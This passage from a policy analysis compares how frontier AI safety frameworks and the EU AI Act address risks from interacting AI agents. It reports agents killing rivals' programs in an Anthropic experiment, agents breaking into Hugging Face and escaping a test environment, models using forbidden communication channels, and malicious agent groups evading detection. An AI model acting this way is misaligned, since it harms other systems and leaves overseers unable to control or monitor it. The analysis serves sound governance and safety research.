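Anthropic has also run a deliberate multi-agent experiment. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave agents access to the same computer system and told each to translate the same Python program into a different programming language. They couldn't all succeed, and none initially knew that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that their rivals were sabotaging them on purpose and had begun killing one another's running programs. A single-agent evaluation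 of the same task could not reveal this tendency, because the agent would have no rivals to suspect.

These findings seem to have had little effect on the company's overall rating. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low in August, but IT之家 reports that the company attributed the change to greater uncertainty about how models behave in cybersecurity work. The policy doesn't specify how many turf wars, or how serious, should delay a release. It does require Anthropic to look for and publish evidence about its models' behaviour, which has some value even without a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

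Anthropic has also reported tests of teams of Claude agents in its system cards, though not always to look for danger. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that using a team of agents raised the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 84.0% to 86.8%. Shen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found that teams can behave less ethically than lone agents. The company therefore has the skills and software to compare the behavior of teams and lone agents for every new model.

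### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around critical capability levels, at which a model or system could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. A model reaches the level for weapons, for example, if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm at a severe scale, according to METR's comparison of policies. One of the research levels requires that AI could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

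The company runs early-warning tests and sets an alert threshold below each level, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches that level. When a model does reach a level, staff have to make a case that the safeguards reduce the risk enough before the company releases the model.

The definition of a critical capability level covers "models or systems", which would allow Google DeepMind to test a team of agents. But the company derives each level from the capabilities a *model* must have to cause the harm. Its published tests for misalignment also focus on single models. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company described 16 tests of whether a model understands its own situation and can get round oversight, but none of whether several models could help one another escape notice.

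Google DeepMind staff have acknowledged the gap. Nine of them and two other researchers argue in a position paper (Goemans et al.) that interaction between agents may have effects "not foreseen in current risk management frameworks", and they don't exempt the company's own framework.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, published in December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further. They argued that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, might first appear in a group of agents that individually fall well short of it. They call this possibility "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent might find company accounts, another extract the figures, a third build a financial model and a fourth check the result. Together they might be able to do an analyst's job, even though none could do it alone.

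If they are right, tests could show that every agent is below a critical capability level even though the group has reached it. Testing each agent more thoroughly would not solve this. The researchers instead propose confining agents to controlled markets that are closed, or only partly open, to the wider economy. Agents would trade under rules that discourage harmful behaviour, build up reputations, and leave records that people can audit.

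It is unclear how likely patchwork AGI is. What a group of agents can achieve is limited because information gets lost when they pass work along, and agents built on similar models make similar mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face divided up the work without a plan, but most were copies of one very capable model, whereas the patchwork hypothesis is about weaker agents with complementary skills. The proposed controlled markets would also do little about agents on the open internet that never enter them. Even so, Google DeepMind's framework has no test for whether the hypothesis is coming true.

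### Collusion as a risk area in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that builds its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits that developers must not cross. Below the yellow line, a developer may release a model and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it needs stronger safeguards and must control the release. Beyond the red line, it must suspend development, deployment or both.

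The framework's method of analysis also makes it easier to account for groups of agents. Assessors consider the model's environment, which can include other agents, and the source of the threat, as well as the capability that makes the harm possible.

The laboratory applied the framework in a technical report that month, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The report identifies seven risk areas: collusion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion. The summary of results places models in a zone for every area except collusion, which suggests that the laboratory had not settled how much collusion is too much.

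*When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, also from July 2025, describes how such a test can work. Qibing Ren and colleagues at the laboratory and at Shanghai Jiao Tong University simulated groups of malicious agents that spread misinformation or committed fraud in online shops. Some groups had a central coordinator and others organised themselves. The self-organised groups did more damage and changed tactics to avoid detection when the simulated platform began to flag content.

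Structure mattered here, although it had made little difference to the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that the malicious groups faced an opponent, so it helped if every member could react at once. But the agents in this experiment were malicious by design, so the results show how useful a group might be to a criminal, not how often agents with ordinary instructions would begin to collude, which is what a developer most needs to know about its own agents.

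Version 1.5 of the technical report, from February 2026, no longer treats collusion as a separate area. It covers five areas and also leaves out biological and chemical risks. The laboratory is unlikely to have decided that biological weapons no longer matter, so the shorter list doesn't prove that it lost interest in collusion. It also continued to study interaction under other headings, testing how well one language model persuades another and observing OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This may be a sensible way to organise the work, but it makes it easier for a later version to omit interaction unnoticed.

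### Five other developers

The table covers Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. For each one, it gives the wording in METR's December 2025 comparison that comes closest to addressing interaction between agents, and what the developer commits to halting if it cannot manage a risk.

| Developer | Dangers listed | Interaction between agents | Closest wording | What the developer may halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
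| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | None | None | Deployment and development |
| Microsoft | Weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy | None | "Advanced Autonomy" | Deployment and development |
| Amazon | Weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | None | "Automated AI R&D" | Deployment |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | None | "Loss of Control" | Deployment |
| NVIDIA | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; discrimination on a large scale | None | "level of autonomy" | Development |

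Some of these headings could cover groups of agents with little rewriting. For example, a swarm of agents that its owner cannot stop is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. Autonomy fits less well because it concerns how much one system can do without people, whether or not it interacts with other agents. Two agents with little autonomy can still make a mistake together, such as buying the wrong flight.

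A developer's thresholds can also exclude groups of agents. Meta's depend on whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a criminal combines agents from several developers and could replace any one agent with a rival's product, each developer can argue that its model made no unique contribution. xAI relies heavily on scores in fixed tests. This approach is precise, but a score for one model doesn't measure what a team of agents can do unless the test uses a team.

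The industry's shared guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), also concentrates on weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. A developer that follows it closely can therefore write a conventional framework without considering what several agents might do together.

### Gains that do not come from the model

A broader explanation for these gaps is that people add abilities to a model after its developer has trained it. Goemans and colleagues call these abilities "non-model gains".

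*Inference gain* comes from using more computing power when a model is running. A small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers had it generate many answers and combine them. *Systems gain* comes from what people build around a model, such as tools or a team of agents. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complicated cyberattack system on top of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Asset gain* comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data.

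Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at hacking tasks, and anyone can easily check whether an attempt has worked. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, fifty attempts at a task have a 1 − 0.95^50 chance of at least one success, or about 92%. But if the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, fifty copies would do no better than one. A buyer who is given only the 5% figure can't tell which of these is true, and so can't tell whether a group of agents is dangerous.

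This criticism goes back to at least 2019, when Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that discussions of AI risk concentrated on accidents and misuse and neglected structural risks, which arise from the way AI changes the incentives and circumstances of everyone involved. Dafoe is now at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the position paper on non-model gains. In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh objected that research on AI catastrophes focused mostly on one decisive event, and argued that many smaller disruptions could accumulate and reinforce one another until society could no longer cope. Because frontier safety frameworks are built around lists of dangerous abilities, they are much better suited to a single decisive event than to this kind of accumulation.

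Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adopted the term "structural risks". It defines them as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or making one system safer. This is close to the definition of multi-agent risk, but the paper sets structural risks aside and concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

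"Non-model gains" and "structural risks" overlap, but they need different remedies. If a team of agents can carry out a cyberattack that one agent can't, the developer can test the team against its existing cyber threshold. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could achieve with a model in a given time. Those resources could be a hundred copies of the model and a week of computing power. Developers can't make a comparable adjustment for a market in which thousands of harmless agents drive prices up, because there is no dangerous ability to find.

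### How much can one developer answer for?

Google DeepMind's paper left out structural risks because they are hard for a developer to address and often require new norms or institutions. This is a reasonable defence, since Google DeepMind cannot inspect a rival's agents or order them to stop, and may not know that its own model is being used in another company's product. Goemans and colleagues themselves conclude that a company that builds a far more capable system on someone else's model is best placed to take at least some responsibility for that system.

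Developers can also reply that a threshold is useless unless someone can measure whether a model has reached it. The position paper concedes much of this. More computing power improves performance fairly predictably, so a developer can forecast inference gain. Systems gain is harder to forecast, and even the current effects of widespread use are difficult to establish. A vague threshold could do harm, because a developer could claim to have met it whatever its agents did.

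Anthropic adopted its research threshold even though it is very hard to measure. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company had already crossed it, but the dispute was still useful because it led outsiders to examine the company's figures and publish their doubts. Anthropic defined the threshold by a result, the pace of progress, and did not need to attribute that result to any single model. It could define a similar threshold for its own groups of agents, such as a limit on how often they shut one another down or hide an exchange from their overseers. The right limit would be uncertain at first, as it was for the pace of research.

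The defence is therefore strong for agents that belong to different companies and for harms that build up across a whole market, but weak for groups of agents that a developer creates itself. Anthropic, for example, discovered that its agents were competing for a shared quota, and it didn't need a new institution to do so.

### How the three frameworks answer the five questions

1. Anthropic does not name interaction between agents in its thresholds, though its February risk report dealt with collusion as part of an argument about sabotage. Google DeepMind does not name it in its critical capability levels, though its researchers do so in their own papers. Shanghai AI Laboratory named collusion as a risk area in 2025 and no longer listed it separately in 2026.

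2. None of the three has a working threshold for interaction. Anthropic's research threshold counts the combined effect of many agents but not how they treat one another. Google DeepMind would have to respond if it tested a team and the team reached an existing level, such as the one for cyberattacks. Shanghai's yellow and red lines come with clear responses, but the 2025 results did not place any model on either side of a line for collusion.

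3. All three organisations have run several agents together. Anthropic has done so in experiments, in teams that search the web and once by accident. Google DeepMind helped to organise the Concordia contest, which was not part of its safety framework. Only in Shanghai did such work belong to the assessment of frontier risks itself.

4. Anthropic monitors its models in internal use, and Anthropic's August report describes automated checks of logs, including logs from training and evaluations. Its policy goes further and aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Central records would help to reconstruct what passed between agents. The strike over the shared notebook went unnoticed for three days, however, so records alone are not enough. Google DeepMind's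 framework provides for monitoring of a model that might undermine human control, without a separate provision for groups. The Shanghai framework expects continuous monitoring even of models in the safest zone, but leaves it to each developer to decide whether to look for interaction.

5. None of the three settles who is responsible when agents belong to different organisations. Anthropic comes closest to addressing other companies. If it is confident that it has a significant lead in highly capable AI, it promises to delay its own work until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. That promise is about competition between developers, and would not help a customer whose Claude agent had been cheated by an agent from another company.

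## The EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike developers' own frameworks, which they can rewrite at any time. Its strictest rules for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The developers of these models, whom the Act calls providers, must look for severe risks and reduce them. Whether they must also look for risks from interactions between agents depends largely on the words "specific to" in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

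### Which companies the rules cover

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for such a designation.

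The independent experts who led the drafting of the relevant rules in the Code of Practice assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years.

The threshold applies to the compute used to train a single model. If a company builds a system from ten models that each took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, the total is four times the threshold, but the presumption applies to none of them. The systemic-risk rules then don't apply unless the Commission designates one of the models, regardless of what the ten can do together.

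Article 55 places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks and their sources. They must also record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

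Providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Providers that haven't signed still have the duties in Article 55 but must show in some other way that they meet them. For signatories, the Commission focuses enforcement on whether they follow the Code, so in practice the Code's wording often matters more to them than the Act's.

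### Can interaction between agents be a systemic risk?

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider to the companies that build on its model and then to their customers.

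A failure involving thousands of interacting agents could easily have a large impact and spread widely. Linking that failure to high-impact capabilities is harder, because interaction happens between models and is not an ability of any single model.

On a narrow reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if weaker systems could not produce it. The experts who led the drafting support this reading. They call the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition and want the Commission to announce that it will apply the rules only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

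Providers can then use much of the evidence about multi-agent risk as a reason to leave that risk out, because the evidence comes from systems less advanced than today's frontier models. Simple algorithms raised margins at German petrol stations, and two copies of GPT-3.5 were enough to block a simulated ambulance. Nugteren's 2026 policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading systems triggered one another and briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although none of them malfunctioned. Because software from 2010 could do this, a provider can argue that such crashes are not specific to frontier models.

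There is also a good case for a broader reading. The definition refers to "models" in the plural, so a risk may not have to come from a single model. Article 55 covers both systemic risks and their sources.

The best support for the broader reading is Recital 110, a passage in the Act's preamble that explains what systemic risks are. It lists the effects of interaction and tool use among the matters that need attention, such as control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure. It also mentions chain reactions that could harm a whole city or field of activity, and it treats a model's autonomy and access to tools as influences on systemic risk. Legislators would have had little reason to include all this if they wanted providers to examine each model in isolation.

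But recital 110 doesn't specify what a model interacts with. "Interaction" might mean contact between AI systems, or only a model's contact with the outside world through its tools. The EU's courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them, so recital 110 can't make a risk systemic if that risk doesn't meet the conditions in Article 3(65).

A practical way to apply the definition is to imagine the same group of agents running on a much weaker model. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have failed, because the agents relied on previously unknown flaws that a weak model could not have found. That risk was specific to advanced capabilities, even though it took a group of agents to produce it on that scale. Petrol prices, by contrast, would have risen even with the weaker model.

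The agent teams that wrote software for sepsis patients are harder to classify under the systemic-risk rules. Srinivasan and colleagues found a much larger safety gap with some newer models than with an older one, which suggests that the danger grew with the models' abilities, but the results didn't carry over from one task to another.

Interaction between agents can therefore be part of a systemic risk, but probably only if their advanced abilities make a real difference to the harm. No court appears to have ruled on this. A provider can gather evidence by running the same group of agents on an older model and then on a newer one. A provider that has tested only single agents has little basis for saying whether the risk is systemic.

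### Two routes to a systemic risk

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how a signatory can meet Article 55. The signatory must identify the systemic risks that stem from its model, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must complete this process before it puts a model on the market, and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

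Measure 2.1 has two routes for identifying risks. One is a fixed list of four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

In the other route, the signatory searches for further risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists possible risks, drawing on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, critical infrastructure and economic security. It then examines the nature and possible sources of each risk to decide which are systemic. The essential characteristics of a systemic risk repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). Other characteristics,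 such as speed, chain reactions and damage that is hard to reverse, support classifying a risk as systemic but are not essential.

None of the four specified risks is multi-agent, though a group of agents can cause one. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), experts describe the Hugging Face breach as an example of both loss of control and cyberattack. The Code's description of cyber offence includes "attack scaling", so a signatory that ignored attacks by many agents would leave out part of that risk. Signatories mostly have to identify price collusion, miscoordination and correlated failure through the search for other risks.

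### Where interaction enters the Code

The table lists the entries that refer to other AI systems or to groups of agents.

| Place in the Code | Wording | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.2, point 9 | "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" | Possible source of risk: a tendency of the model |
| Appendix 1.3.2, point 10 | "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" | Possible source of risk: a tendency of the model |
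| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" | Possible source of risk: something available to the model |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" | Possible source of risk: the model's surroundings |
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents" | Example of a safeguard |

A signatory has to consider sources when it analyses the risks on its list, but it doesn't have to test for every source. The safeguard in the last row is also optional, because Measure 5.1 lists safeguards of this kind only as examples, along with others such as filtering the model's outputs. A signatory can choose different safeguards if they are appropriate to the risk. Nugteren, who also works at Microsoft AI, overstates the measure by writing that the Code "requires" safeguards of this kind.

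The Code classifies collusion, miscoordination and conflict as tendencies of a model, which could also lead testers to look for them in the wrong place. Nugteren objects that testing one model's tendencies can't detect dynamics that exist only when models interact. A tester can learn something by giving a model a scripted accomplice and seeing whether it colludes. But such a test wouldn't show how a bad idea spreads through hundreds of agents, or whether agents that each behave acceptably interfere with one another. Point 12 fits these cases better because it treats interaction as part of the model's surroundings.

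The list of risk sources has no separate entry for correlated failure. A signatory could infer the risk from two listed sources, a model's lack of reliability and its number of users. But neither entry would prompt the signatory to ask whether the failures happen at the same time, which is what makes a shared flaw so dangerous.

The law firm Freshfields dates the Code's three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed on 10 July 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on miscoordination, conflict and collusion appeared in February 2025, so the published version could have influenced only the third draft and the final text. The shared vocabulary doesn't prove that it did, since researchers had discussed these failures for years.

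The Commission seems to give little weight to the Code's entries on collusion, miscoordination and conflict. Its guidance on AI agents omits them when listing the parts of the Code that deal with agentic use, though it includes interactions with other AI systems and safe agent ecosystems. The list is only illustrative, and the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

### Does Appendix 3 require tests with several agents?

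Appendix 3 contains the standards for model evaluations. It does not mention tests in which several agents interact, but some of its general requirements could make such a test necessary.

Testers have to match the expected use of the model, for instance by giving it equivalent tools and scaffolding. Expected use includes the uses the provider plans and any known uses of similar models that the provider can't rule out for the new one. A provider that sells a coding tool in which one agent directs several others would therefore find it hard to defend testing the model only as a single agent. Testers also have to elicit as much capability from the model as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. For example, they should run a hundred copies that share notes if those attackers would.

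Measure 3.2 adds open-ended testing, partly to find unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties", and lists simulations as a possible method. Evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond common best practice. The duty can therefore grow as research advances, without an amendment. Once researchers have shown how to compare a team of agents with a single agent at reasonable cost, a provider will find it harder to justify leaving the comparison out.

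A provider could meet these requirements by running a team of agents and measuring only how well it does the job, not whether its members deceive one another. The provider probably doesn't have to include other companies' agents, since they aren't part of the model's scaffolding. The Code's requirement for enough computing power for "parallel execution" refers to running tests side by side, not to agents that affect one another.

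Nugteren wants the Commission to require providers to test how their models interact with other agents wherever they can foresee that the models will work alongside them. She concedes that nobody can test every possible partner, so she proposes testing a sample of situations, such as competition or conflicting instructions, and creating test environments that several providers can share. She also suggests that providers disclose when they have done no multi-agent testing. This would take almost no effort, and companies that build on their models would then know which tests they need to run themselves.

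Her main experimental evidence is weaker than it first appears. She cites a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues in which a combination of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. She attributes the failure solely to interaction, but the study is about adversaries who misuse a combination of safe models, and those models need not interact at all, as in the divided hacking job described earlier. The study supports testing models in combination, but it doesn't show how often agents cause harm when no one is misusing them.

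### Trading agents on a power grid

A made-up example shows how much the outcome depends on the provider's choices. Suppose 200 companies each own a 10-megawatt battery on the same power grid, and all use trading agents built on one signatory's model. An agent that switches from selling at full power to buying at full power changes the grid's balance by 20 megawatts. The grid operator holds enough reserve for a sudden change of 1,000 megawatts.

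One agent's switch uses 2% of the reserve, so testing a single agent would reveal nothing alarming. If 50 agents switch in the same direction at once, they use up the whole reserve. If all 200 respond to the same price signal in the same way, the change is 4,000 megawatts, four times what the operator can handle. The surge in demand would then raise the price, which could make all the agents sell again and swing the grid the other way. Every agent is trying to earn money for its owner, and none is colluding.

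#### Identification

The provider has to assess the four specified risks, but none of them clearly covers this case. Nobody is attacking the grid, and every owner can still shut down its own agent. The provider therefore has to identify the risk through its search for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include critical infrastructure, so the provider ought to consider the grid if it can foresee that customers will use the model for energy trading.

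The provider could lawfully stop here if it concluded in good faith that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. One reason to think so is that simple programs that follow the same price rule could also switch all at once. The AI Office could reply that only advanced agents would adapt to the market well enough for 200 companies to trust them with their batteries, or that the agents' sophisticated strategies converge in ways that simple rules don't. The provider would still have to describe its identification process in the Model Report, so there would be a record if it dropped the risk.

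#### Scenario

If the provider does identify the risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to develop "appropriate" scenarios, but the Code does not specify how many or how detailed they must be. The provider could write a scenario in which a single agent misreads a price, or one in which a criminal uses the model to sabotage a power station, and omit the scenario with 200 agents if it could justify the narrower set as adequate. Its documents would then cover the risk to the grid but not the interaction between agents.

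#### Analysis

The provider next gathers information, evaluates the model, works out how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. A good evaluation would put many agents into a simulated market where their trades move the price. It would vary the number of agents and the mix of models, and record the largest swing in power.

The provider might instead test one agent against recorded prices, which don't react to the agent. It could probably defend this if it didn't know how energy companies use the model, because Appendix 3 ties the test set-up to uses the provider plans or knows about. The Code also accepts an estimate in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Independent evaluators normally have to run tests as well, but under the same standards, so they don't have to include more agents either.

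#### Acceptance

Under Measure 4.1, a provider normally defines measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities. For a risk outside the four specified ones, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility would help because the danger depends on how many agents act together. The provider could decide, for example, that the combined swing must stay below 500 megawatts in 99.9% of simulated days, which leaves half the reserve as a safety margin. But it could also choose a criterion that covers only single agents, such as a limit on each agent's trades, and stop once the model met it.

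If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting its use or adding safeguards, and then assess the risk again. For instance, it could require customers who use the model for trading to add random delays so that their agents don't all switch in the same second.

A provider that stops at any of these points may not have satisfied the law. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and that signatories should interpret its measures in light of their purpose. The AI Office could therefore challenge a narrow scenario or an unrealistic test. But because the Code doesn't explicitly require a test with several agents, the AI Office would have to base its challenge on what is "appropriate".

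#### If the grid fails

A provider must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. A six-hour blackout is serious but perhaps not irreversible, in which case the provider would have ten days if someone died, or 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns of its model's role, which might take weeks if 200 companies each run an agent and see only their own behaving normally.

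### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request technical documentation, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

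*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum once a provider's turnover exceeds €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report published by KIRO 7. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also complained that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI, and proposed a special unit to do so. Such a unit would be well placed to notice risks that can't be seen in any single provider's report.

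In late August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

This power could be especially useful for multi-agent risk, because rival companies are reluctant to test their models together. The Commission already receives confidential reports from all of them and could in principle run several companies' models in one simulated market. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it has not announced that it will use them for groups of agents.

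The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying in early November that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If that is right, a regime that relies on providers' reports will miss some multi-agent incidents even when every provider is honest.

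The Commission may also lack authority over some of what happened. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing under real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on a Euronews report, experts therefore doubt that the Act covers the incidents. A Commission official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

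The official's view seems more sensible, because an attack on another company's servers is no longer a test in the ordinary sense. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules would largely miss the groups of agents that developers run internally, even though one such group caused the most serious known multi-agent incident.

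OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions on 24 November, KultureGeek reports. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as the companies' failure to assess risk. Such a case might establish whether a provider should have foreseen what its agents would do once they could communicate.

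The Commission has shown a few signs of paying attention to how agents interact. In September, it noted that OpenAI's models had used forbidden communication channels, according to etailment. One part of a Commission tender for technical help on AI safety is for evaluating agents, though these evaluations may not involve several agents at once.

The Code's signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered copyright and monitoring after release. The participants apparently did not discuss interaction between agents. The meeting took place four days before OpenAI announced its part in the breach. In November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on technological developments. *The EU AI Act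 Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the topics as capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Interaction may have come up under incidents, but as of early December neither the Commission nor the taskforce appears to have published a position on multi-agent risk.

### The EU rules and the five questions

1. The Code names collusion, miscoordination, conflict and interaction with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk, which is more than OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's framework does. It does not name correlated failure, and none of the four risks that every signatory must assess is about interaction.

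2. No threshold applies specifically to a group of agents. If a signatory does identify a systemic risk from interaction, however, it has to set criteria for accepting the risk and may not release the model until it meets them. The response is therefore strict, but the signatory has considerable influence over whether it ever becomes necessary.

3. The Code does not expressly require testers to run several agents together. The requirement to match expected use probably makes such tests necessary when a provider plans to offer its model as a team of agents. It is much less likely to cover agents from different companies that meet on a market.

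4. Signatories must monitor their models after release, including inside AI systems that they provide or use themselves. Before release, they have to evaluate a model repeatedly during development, and protect it against insider threats, which under the Code can include AI models. None of these duties requires a record of what passes between agents, and the exemption for research may limit what the Commission can enforce inside a developer.

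5. Each provider answers for the systemic risks that stem from its own model. The Code encourages providers to cooperate and share information, but it doesn't divide responsibility among them when harm arises between their models. The Act places separate duties on companies that build or use high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to run critical infrastructure.

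## EU rules when agents come from several providers

The AI Act regulates AI models separately from AI systems, which are the products that companies build around models. If a software company builds a recruitment agent on someone else's model, the model's provider has the duties discussed earlier, and the software company has other duties as the provider of a system. An employer that uses the agent is a "deployer" and has duties too. The Act doesn't define "AI agent", but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system.

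Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to those it classifies as "high-risk". EU legislators have delayed these duties, so the earliest will apply from December 2027.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Classification depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, not its design. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside approval under certain EU safety laws, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for certain uses in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education, critical infrastructure or employment. Technology used to summarise meeting notes may carry few obligations, but it becomes high-risk when a provider sells it to rank job applicants.

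General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their customers decide what to do with them. The European Commission addressed this in draft guidelines in May 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material suggests otherwise. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human review of the results does not change the classification. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

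Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must keep identifying and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. But Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information.

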